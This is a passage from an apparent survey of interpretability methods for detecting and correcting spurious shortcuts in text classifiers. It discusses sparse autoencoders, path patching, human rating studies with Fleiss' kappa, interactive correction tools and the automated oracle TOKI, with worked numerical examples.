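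Two rare features can have a high NPMI with each other, unlike a rare phrase and a common label in DISCO. If both features occur only in the same 3 texts out of 1,000, their NPMI is 1. This helps the toolkit find small groups of odd texts, but it also gives high scores to coincidences.

To test the toolkit, Jiang and colleagues added 10 artificial texts to 990 texts from the Pile, a large mixed collection. The artificial texts contained three kinds of planted correlation: Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The toolkit recovered pairs of features that matched the planted correlations. The researchers also gave a language model the same texts in ten shuffled orders and asked for up to ten correlations, and it found the planted ones only some of the time.

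This comparison favours the toolkit. The language model could give at most ten answers, and the planted correlations had to be among them. The 65,536 features form more than two billion pairs, but the researchers knew which ones to look for among the high scores. They acknowledge that a user has to sort through the results by hand.

In 5,000 comments from CivilComments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. This is only an association in the data, but UNMASK's edits suggest that BERT relies on identity words when trained on this dataset.

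Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, a chatbot model, and found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts were associated with features for "hope" in the answers. Many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then tested the trained model with new prompts that varied five properties. Questions with several parts and a named character triggered the phrase, to some extent even when the question was about programming. The association gave the researchers a hypothesis about the model, which they tested by changing the prompts. Tulu 3 generates text, but the same two steps would work for a classifier.

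### From internal features to predictions and errors

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that applies an SAE to the classifier itself. The paper's example is a BERT model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The SAE has 6,144 features, of which 8 are active for each token. For every feature, SAEfarer collects the articles that activate it and counts their predicted and true labels.

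Users can rank the features by predicted label, true label, or both. Choosing Business as the predicted label and Sci/Tech as the true label puts the features with the largest share of that error first. Choosing only a predicted label ranks them by the precision of a rule such as "this feature → Sports". One feature associated with correct Sports predictions is active on game statistics.

A feature's name can be narrower than what activates it. One feature is most active on mentions of the Space Shuttle, but it is also weakly active on the word "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. SAEfarer counts an article even if the feature is only weakly active in it, so a rule about the "Space Shuttle feature" would cover that text too.

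Kerrigan and colleagues say that their rankings show correlations, not causes. A feature for hostages may correlate with the label World because the classifier uses it, or because most articles about hostages are international news. Associations with errors can also mislead. When five doctoral students tried the tool, some found features with high error rates, but the model's confusion on those texts seemed reasonable. The tool showed only a few words around each token, so the students couldn't tell whether the prediction or the "true" label was wrong.

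Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, build rules directly from a network's neurons, without an SAE. For each class, their method looks for neurons whose activation z separates it from the others at some threshold t:

purity(t) = share of the class with z ≥ t + share of other inputs with z < t

A neuron that separates the class perfectly scores 2, and one that carries no information scores about 1. The method keeps the best neurons for each class and uses a decision tree to combine them into short rules. On four datasets of numerical inputs, these rules reproduced 90% to 93% of the networks' predictions.

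Readers can't interpret a rule about neurons in a text classifier until someone connects the neurons to words. Geng and colleagues do this by masking a keyword and checking whether the neuron's activation falls below the threshold. This intervention shows that the neuron responds to the word, but not that the neuron changes the predicted label. The test also covers only keywords that someone has thought of in advance.

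### Removing features from a biased classifier

To test whether an internal feature affects a prediction, researchers can set its activity to zero and let the rest of the model run. SHIFT, a method Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this technique to repair a biased classifier. In their demonstration, the classifier learns to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier can use gender instead of profession. A person reads descriptions of the SAE features that most affect the classifier's output and removes those that concern gender. A test set with men and women in both professions then shows whether the classifier has become better at recognising the profession.

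In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) count this among the few cases where SAEs have helped with a practical task, but note that each of these studies examined a single example in detail.

An automated version replaces the person with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to recognise the unwanted property. It removes the features that contribute most to the probe's answer. The result is scored as the share of the lost accuracy that the removal restores:

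score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with unbiased training − accuracy before)

If removing the features raised accuracy from 60% to 81%, and a classifier trained on unbiased data reached 90%, the score would be 0.7. Gadgil and colleagues report that combining several SAEs can remove spurious correlations better than using one.

The automated version makes SAEs easy to compare, but it is less useful for finding unknown shortcuts. Training the probe requires texts labelled for gender, so someone must already suspect that the classifier uses gender. In the original version, a person could notice an unexpected feature in the list. Neither version proves that the classifier has stopped using the property, because other features may carry the same information.

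### Actors' names traced to attention heads

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) looked for the parts of a model that process a shortcut. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify excerpts from IMDB film reviews. In the training data, they inserted one actor's name only into positive reviews and another's only into negative ones. The names appeared in 72 of 24,862 reviews (about 0.3%), far less often than the planted phrases in DISCO's experiments.

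The model still learned to rely on the actors' names. On average over four training runs, it classified 84% of positive reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54% when the researchers inserted the "negative" actor. For negative reviews, inserting the "positive" actor lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the opposite actor. Even a name that occurred in only 0.1% of the reviews, and with its usual label only 80% of the time, lowered accuracy by 4 points.

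To locate the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a review that contains the shortcut name.
2. Run it on a copy with a random name of the same length and gender, and store what each component computes.
3. Run it on the first review again, but replace the output of one component with its stored output.

If the third run changes the difference between the scores for the two labels, that component helps to carry the shortcut. Attention head 2 in layer 11 caused the largest change, and two heads in layer 10 caused smaller ones. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and these heads took information from the position of the name and added it to the position where the model predicts the label.

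GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations at the actor's name can't reflect anything later in the review. In an example from Eshuijs and colleagues, a reviewer starts watching a Morgan Freeman film excitedly but dozes off immediately. If an attention head derives a label from the name, it does so before "dozed off" can affect it, which they call a premature decision.

Two further tests support their account. In the first, they gave the model positive reviews with a random name, but along the path they had found, they inserted the activations produced by the "negative" actor's name. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 for the actual name, so this path carries more than half of the effect. In the second, they switched off the heads that contributed most to the label. In the model they tested, this cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, while accuracy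 on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The "negative" actor's name now lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, but the "positive" actor's name still lowered it by about 11.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used the same heads to score words. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, separated shortcut names from random ones about as reliably as LIME and left a wider gap between the two groups' scores. It needs one run of the model, while LIME used 3,000. But a model may store information about a whole sentence at the final full stop, and the method would then wrongly mark the full stop as important. The experiments cover only actors' names in one small model, and models may process other shortcuts differently.

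### Comparison with simpler methods

An SAE takes a lot of computing to train, so it should do something simpler methods can't. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-9B. They trained five ordinary kinds of probe on the raw activations and additional probes on SAE features, then chose the best probe for each task on validation data. With plenty of training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance. SAEs brought no consistent gain when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

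One of their datasets, for telling ChatGPT text from human text, contains a spurious feature. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A single SAE feature that was active mainly on full stops ranked a random ChatGPT text above a random human one 82% of the time. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most to punctuation.

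The researchers conclude that a simple baseline could have led to the same discovery. This is a fair objection to claims that only an SAE can find such cues, although they found this one with an SAE and turned to the baseline afterwards. They also grant that an SAE can list several separate features, while an ordinary probe combines everything it uses into one score. A readable list could help a person looking for an unknown shortcut, even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

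One result does favour SAEs. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, about 25% of the labels differed from those given by a panel of three language models. On the sentences where they differed, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text matched the panel's labels much better than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels did.

A feature with a plausible description can respond to fewer inputs than the description covers. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", found English sentences with that phrase almost perfectly, with a ranking score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

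### Does a feature respond to meaning or to words?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that other researchers might take as signs of reasoning. They chose features that were more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. But words such as "wait" and "let" are also more common in worked solutions, so a feature that responds only to these words would also be selected.

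A simplified calculation shows why an SAE might favour words over reasoning. Suppose an activation vector has a component of size 1 in one direction, representing a recurring word, and another component of the same total size spread over 100 directions, representing the many forms reasoning can take. The part in each of those 100 directions then has a typical size of 0.1. If the SAE's directions match these exactly, the sparsity penalty subtracts λ/2 from the size of the part in each direction and sets it to zero if nothing is left. With λ = 0.6, the word component shrinks to 0.7, but the reasoning component almost disappears. On average, at most about 0.3% of the reasoning component's squared size survives, according to a bound derived by Ma and colleagues.

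They then tested real features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each of the 100 strongest candidates, they took a few of the words that activated it most and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active. These figures include small effects and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, so not all of these features depend mainly on single words.

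For each of 248 remaining features, a language model tried to write texts that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and to paraphrase reasoning texts so that they no longer activated it. None of the features passed. The test is very strict because the language model could make up to ten rounds of attempts against each feature. The result would be easier to interpret if the same procedure had also been run on features whose meaning is clear. Ma and colleagues add that models may represent reasoning across many features at once, which their test of single features can't rule out.

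The study concerns language models, but the same confusion could affect rules about a classifier. A feature that responds only to "wait" might still reveal a shortcut, since the classifier may rely on that word too. The problem is naming the feature "reasoning", because a person would probably accept the rule "reasoning → good essay" but would reject "'wait' → good essay". One could find out which rule describes the classifier better by inserting "wait" into essays without any reasoning and recording both the feature's activity and the predicted label.

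## How people judge which rules are spurious

An experiment can show that a classifier reacts to a phrase, but only someone who knows the task can judge whether the phrase is a good reason for the label. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) describes a network feature that responds to "love love", "love my" and "loves his". These phrases are good evidence for "positive" in a sentiment classifier, but they are useless for sorting products into categories because people love all kinds of products.

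### Inspecting three rules

This walk-through uses three rules for a classifier of film reviews: "'this film' → negative", "'n't' → negative" and "'the best movie' → positive". Zhang and colleagues give all three as examples, the last only to illustrate their notation. The reviews and numbers here are invented.

The inspector first reads each rule and asks whether a careful reader would choose the label from the phrase alone. "This film" names the subject and expresses no opinion. "N't" reverses a statement, so its effect depends on the words around it. "The best movie" is usually praise.

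Next, the inspector reads a random sample of the reviews that match each rule. Most of the negative reviews with "this film" might also contain "dull" or "a mess", which could explain the predictions on their own. Negative reviews with "n't" might contain "doesn't work" or "isn't funny", where the negation is part of the criticism.

Exceptions are often more informative, especially reviews in which the classifier follows the rule and gets the label wrong. Suppose 70 positive reviews contain "n't" and the classifier labels 28 of them negative, an error rate of 40%, compared with 5% for positive reviews without "n't". The difference suggests that negation misleads the classifier, but positive reviews with negations may just be harder to classify.

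To find out, the inspector alters some of the texts. The right edit depends on what the phrase does in the sentence:

| Rule | Original text | Altered text | Response of a sound classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this film" → negative | This film won me over | It won me over | Positive both times |
| "n't" → negative | You won't be disappointed | You will be pleased | Positive both times |
| "n't" → negative | It isn't funny | It is funny | Changes to positive |
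| "the best movie" → positive | The best movie of the year | Far from the best movie of the year | Changes to negative |

Suppose the classifier labels the first two originals negative and their altered versions positive, but labels the last two pairs correctly. If other reviews give the same results, the inspector can decide that "this film" is irrelevant and the classifier should ignore it. The inspector can also accept "the best movie" as a good reason, because the classifier also responds to words that cancel the praise.

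"N't" is harder to judge. Like "not" in language inference, it matters to the task, but a rule based on it alone is unsound. Labelling both "n't" and "this film" simply as "spurious" would hide this difference, and someone might then remove a word the classifier needs.

### DISCO's rating study

Zhang and colleagues asked four machine learning developers to judge rules that DISCO had extracted from BERT, SBERT and the LSTM. The rules came from the four original datasets, without planted phrases. Each developer independently decided whether each rule was a "wrong reason", meaning that it made no sense or was implausible for the task. For example, a pattern of punctuation marks makes no sense, while "'in its' → positive" is implausible for judging sentiment.

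The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all rules. Pₑ is the share expected by chance, which for two possible verdicts is the square of the overall share of "wrong reason" verdicts plus the square of the overall share of "acceptable" ones. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

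Take an invented example with four raters, who form six pairs, and five rules:

| Rule | "Wrong reason" | "Acceptable" | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| E | 0 | 4 | 6 of 6 |

In total, 24 of 30 pairs agree, so P is 0.8. Twelve of the 20 verdicts are "wrong reason", so Pₑ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

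Kappa depends on how raters distinguish between rules, so it is undefined if all raters give every rule the same verdict. P and Pₑ are then both 1, and the formula becomes 0/0 even though the raters agree completely.

For MultiRC, Zhang and colleagues report complete agreement and a perfect kappa. Under the kappa formula, that score is possible only if the developers unanimously accepted some rules and unanimously rejected the others. But the published MultiRC rules all look like wrong reasons, such as a question mark in the query paired with "al qaeda's" in the passage. If the developers rejected every rule, kappa would be undefined, and the perfect score would be a convention for that case. Either way, agreement that such rules are absurd is little evidence of how people judge difficult ones.

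For BERT and SBERT on CLIMATE-FEVER, kappa was at least 0.54, which the researchers call high. If the developers gave the two verdicts equally often, a kappa of 0.54 would mean that any two of them disagreed on about 23% of the rules. This agreement is well above chance, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement about which rules need fixing.

The lowest kappa the paper discusses is −0.041, for the LSTM on SST-2. Zhang and colleagues attribute it mainly to very short rules such as "'n't' → negative" and conclude that the distinction between right and wrong reasons is subjective. This is plausible for a word like "n't", but kappa can also be near zero when raters agree about almost everything. For example, if raters unanimously accept 16 of 19 rules and accept the other three with one dissenting vote each, about 92% of the pairs of verdicts on the same rule agree. Kappa is still −0.041, because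 agreement by chance would be about as high when almost every verdict is "acceptable". Something like this may have happened, since the researchers found that most of the high-coverage rules for BERT on the same dataset were correct. Counts of each verdict would show whether the developers were really divided.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the developers were right, because the study had no known answers to compare their verdicts with. The researchers could have provided some by mixing in rules for the phrases they had planted in their other experiment. The study also had no comparison group that saw local explanations, so it can't show that rules make wrong reasons easier to find than local explanations do. The paper's abstract describes DISCO as supporting "interactive explanations", but the developers only rated finished rules and did not use an interactive tool to search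 for examples, alter texts or correct a classifier.

### Letting people correct the classifier

Other studies let people act on their judgments, so the researchers could measure whether the classifier improved. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders by topic. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability that message d belongs in folder c as follows:

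P(c | d) ∝ P(c) · Π P(w | c)^f

P(c) is the folder's share of all messages, and f is the number of times the word w occurs in the message. The program shows the words behind a prediction, with larger letters for words that more strongly favour one folder over the other. Users can add words, remove them or change their importance. Kulesza and colleagues report that this approach increased participants' understanding of the system by 52%. Participants also corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional system without explanations.

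These results show that people can use explanations well under favourable conditions. Naive Bayes multiplies one factor for each word, so a display of words and folder sizes can describe it exactly, which is impossible for BERT. The researchers also chose text classification partly because it let them use topics that many people know something about, such as popular sports.

FIND applies a similar idea to a convolutional neural network, which looks for short word sequences in a text. Each network has 30 features, and a word cloud for each one shows the training phrases that activate it. Ten crowd workers judge each cloud. For restaurant reviews, they decide whether it conveys positive sentiment, negative sentiment or neither, and the researchers compare the answers with how the network uses the feature. People can then disable a feature by setting its column in a matrix Q to zero:

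p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f contains the feature activities, W the weights that connect them to the labels, and b one offset per label. ⊙ multiplies matching entries of W and Q, and softmax turns the results into probabilities p. The last layer is then retrained with the remaining features.

In a first experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used small training sets of 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews so that some features would be poor. They ranked the features by the workers' answers, divided them into three groups of ten, and disabled different groups. If the workers judged well, disabling the features they rated highest should reduce the classifier's performance the most. The DISCO study doesn't include this kind of check on human judgment.

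Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude from this and two further experiments that people can improve networks trained on biased data, or on texts that differ from the test texts. But they note from earlier research that one filter in such a network can detect several phrases, so disabling a feature to remove a spurious phrase may also remove a useful one. They asked about whole features because fixes for individual predictions can together make the classifier worse.

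### Corrections with mixed results

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, tested corrections in plain language, but for image classifiers. They showed images from one class to 26 non-experts, with the images the classifier got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other. Participants completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". A model that compares images with text then split the training images by whether they matched the description, and the researchers retrained the classifier's last layer to do well on both groups.

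One classifier had to distinguish land birds from water birds and relied on the background. The other had to recognise blond hair and relied on gender. Participants took 2.7 minutes per dataset on average. The table shows accuracy in percent, both for the group on which the classifier did worst and overall:

| Training | Birds: worst group | Birds: overall | Hair: worst group | Hair: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
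| Standard | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| With a non-expert's description (average) | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| With groups labelled image by image | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

The improvement on hair colour is large for a few minutes' work. On birds, accuracy on the worst group rose by 6.4 points, but overall accuracy fell by almost 12. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often people will use the classifier on birds against unusual backgrounds.

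The averages also overstate the participants' success, because Lee and colleagues used each person's best description, chosen by the worst-group accuracy it produced. Someone with an unfamiliar classifier wouldn't know which of their descriptions was best. The participants' other suggestions for the hair classifier included "teeth", "signs" and "hats or bows". However, some participants found errors the researchers hadn't expected, such as mistakes on people with bleached or dark blond hair.

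*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for text classifiers that lists words by their average attribution score. Its example is a BERT model that labels "There is a big difference between muslims and terrorists" as hate speech. The user can click on "muslims", read the texts that contain it, and mark the word as unimportant. The tool then retrains the classifier with an extra loss term that penalizes attribution scores for differing from the user's corrections.

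To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers simulated the users. For hate speech, they marked terms for social groups as unimportant and retrained another language model, BigBird, in six ways. The six versions differed in which texts were corrected and in the form of the penalty. The researchers tested each version on three datasets from other sources, and accuracy fell in 8 of the 18 comparisons. On one dataset, it started at 64.5% and ended between 59.3% and 67.9%, depending on the version. So a correct judgment about a word can make a classifier less accurate, depending on how the program applies it.

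Corrections for sentiment worked better. The researchers used words that people had marked as evidence in film reviews, and with one form of the penalty, accuracy on a second collection of film reviews rose from 82.0% to 94.5%. With the same form, accuracy on product reviews fell slightly, from 89.1% to 88.4%.

Only two graduate students used the tool for the paper's timing test. They needed about 60 seconds per text to correct the model's explanations, compared with about 110 seconds to mark the important words themselves. Lee and colleagues did not report whether the faster annotations were as good as those made from scratch. Correcting existing highlights could save time partly because people accept suggestions they wouldn't have made themselves.

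Corrections can do harm, so people need to be able to reverse them and check the result on data from another source. Kulesza and colleagues made reversibility one of their design principles because earlier studies had found that users' feedback could make predictions worse. UNMASK's repairs, which involved no human feedback, had similarly mixed results.

### Accepting bad rules and rejecting good ones

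People can notice that an explanation looks wrong and still accept the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three gradient methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

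A normal model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods. A model that relied on the background received 2, 2 and 3, so participants doubted it more but did not clearly reject it. Most of them said the heatmap hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because its predictions were wrong.

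Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they were familiar with dog breeds. Many inspectors of text classifiers are also familiar with the task, since most people can tell whether a film review is positive. If most predictions look right, an inspector may excuse an odd rule such as "'because he's' → negative".

Rules that sound sensible are a different problem because they give the inspector no reason to look further. The rule "'the best movie' → positive" seems fine until someone checks how the classifier handles "far from the best movie". Cesarini and colleagues compared explanation formats and found that people also preferred explanations whose words fitted the task. Inspectors who start with the strangest rules will tend to leave out plausible ones.

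An inspector who doesn't know enough about the subject can also reject a good rule. In EluciDebug's example, "stanley" is strong evidence that a message is about hockey rather than baseball. Someone who has never heard of the Stanley Cup, hockey's best-known trophy, would mistake this for an accidental link to a person's name. Reading a few complete messages would correct the mistake, but a list of rules or a few words of context might not.

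DISCO produced 154 rules for BERT on Movies alone. At one minute per rule, about the time XMD's users needed per text, a single developer would need more than two and a half hours to inspect them, not counting any time spent altering texts. Zhang and colleagues present global rules as a way to reduce human effort, but they did not report how long their developers took or whether the developers became less careful towards the end of the list.

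Shortening the list has a drawback too. Kulesza and colleagues warn against overwhelming users, but point out that showing only the ten most important of a model's 10,000 features leaves out information the model uses. Grouping similar rules would lose less information, as long as the inspector can open each group. It would be good to show the remaining rules with the most errors first, then a random sample of the rest, so that someone also checks rules that look harmless.

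### Automating the judgment

Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, tried to do without the human judge. In software testing, an oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's response is acceptable. Their oracle, TOKI, looks at correct predictions and decides whether the most influential words are related to the label:

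1. It uses a local method such as LIME to find influential words in training texts that the classifier labels correctly.
2. It represents the words as vectors, called embeddings, and groups words with similar vectors.
3. It selects the groups whose average vector is close to that of the label's name. The words in these groups become the label's keywords.
4. For a new prediction, it checks whether each influential word is closer to a keyword or to one of the other words. If the related words have a total attribution score at least as high as the unrelated ones, it calls the prediction trustworthy.

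Grouping allows TOKI to recognise indirect connections. "Extension" has no obvious link to "computer", for example, but it is close to "file", which does.

The researchers tested TOKI on 8,086 predictions with labels derived from human judgments or annotations. With LIME, it did as follows:

| Texts | Untrustworthy predictions | Accuracy of TOKI | Accuracy of always answering "trustworthy" | Untrustworthy predictions found |
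|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | 47 of 358 | 93.0% | 86.9% | 63.8% |
| Posts about mental health | 739 of 1,945 | 87.8% | 62.0% | 77.5% |
| Hate speech | 304 of 3,306 | 93.3% | 90.8% | 66.1% |
| Software issues | 45 of 2,232 | 95.8% | 98.0% | 68.9% |
| Six other datasets | 19 of 245 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 73.7% |

Always answering "trustworthy" would be as accurate as TOKI on the last set and more accurate on software issues. TOKI misses between 22% and 36% of the untrustworthy predictions. According to the paper's abstract, TOKI is 142% more accurate than a baseline that uses only the classifier's confidence, but the largest increase in these results is 46%, from 0.640 to 0.933.

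TOKI is more useful for deciding which predictions a person should check first. On the software issues, its error rates imply that it flags about 112 of the 2,232 predictions, and that 31 of these are untrustworthy. Someone who read only the flagged predictions, 5% of the total, would find about two thirds of the untrustworthy ones and miss the other 14.

The human standard is also indirect for the mental health posts and the hate speech, which make up almost two thirds of the predictions. Nguyen Tung and colleagues counted one of these predictions as trustworthy if annotators had marked at least half of the words in its explanation as evidence for the label, but nobody judged the explanation itself. Like TOKI, this standard measures whether an explanation looks reasonable, so a prediction counts as trustworthy even if LIME highlights sensible words but misses the ones the classifier depends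 on.

The paper's opening example has stronger evidence. A BERT model correctly labeled a product review as negative, but LIME's top words included "back", "anything" and "through". When the researchers removed some of these words, the prediction became positive, although the review still contained phrases such as "too slow" and "give up". Adding the three words to a positive review changed its prediction to negative. These changes are evidence that the model relies on the words, which is suspicious because the words are unrelated to sentiment.

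TOKI judges single predictions, but one could apply its criterion to rules. It would probably flag "'this film' → negative" and accept "'the best movie' → positive". It might accept "'n't' → negative" for the wrong reason, since "negative" is also a grammatical term for words like "not". The embeddings can also contain the prejudices of the texts they come from. If "muslims" is close to "terrorist" in those texts, TOKI may accept "muslims" as a keyword for hate speech. Nguyen Tung and colleagues combine six kinds of embedding to reduce such bias, but this doesn't help if all six have the same bias.

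A language model could read the whole rule, a description of the task and some exceptions, which would give it more information than the similarity between words. It would still need testing on rules with known answers. The Clarify experiments suggest that a person can add to an automatic search. An automatic method proposed "goat" as a source of errors on pictures of bighorn sheep, although the word mostly describes the animal itself. Retraining with that method's suggestions lowered accuracy on the difficult images it had identified from 45.2% to 44.3%. Retraining with human descriptions raised accuracy on the images those descriptions identified from 21.1% to 28.7%. However, the researchers wrote these descriptions themselves, so it is unclear whether other people would do as well.
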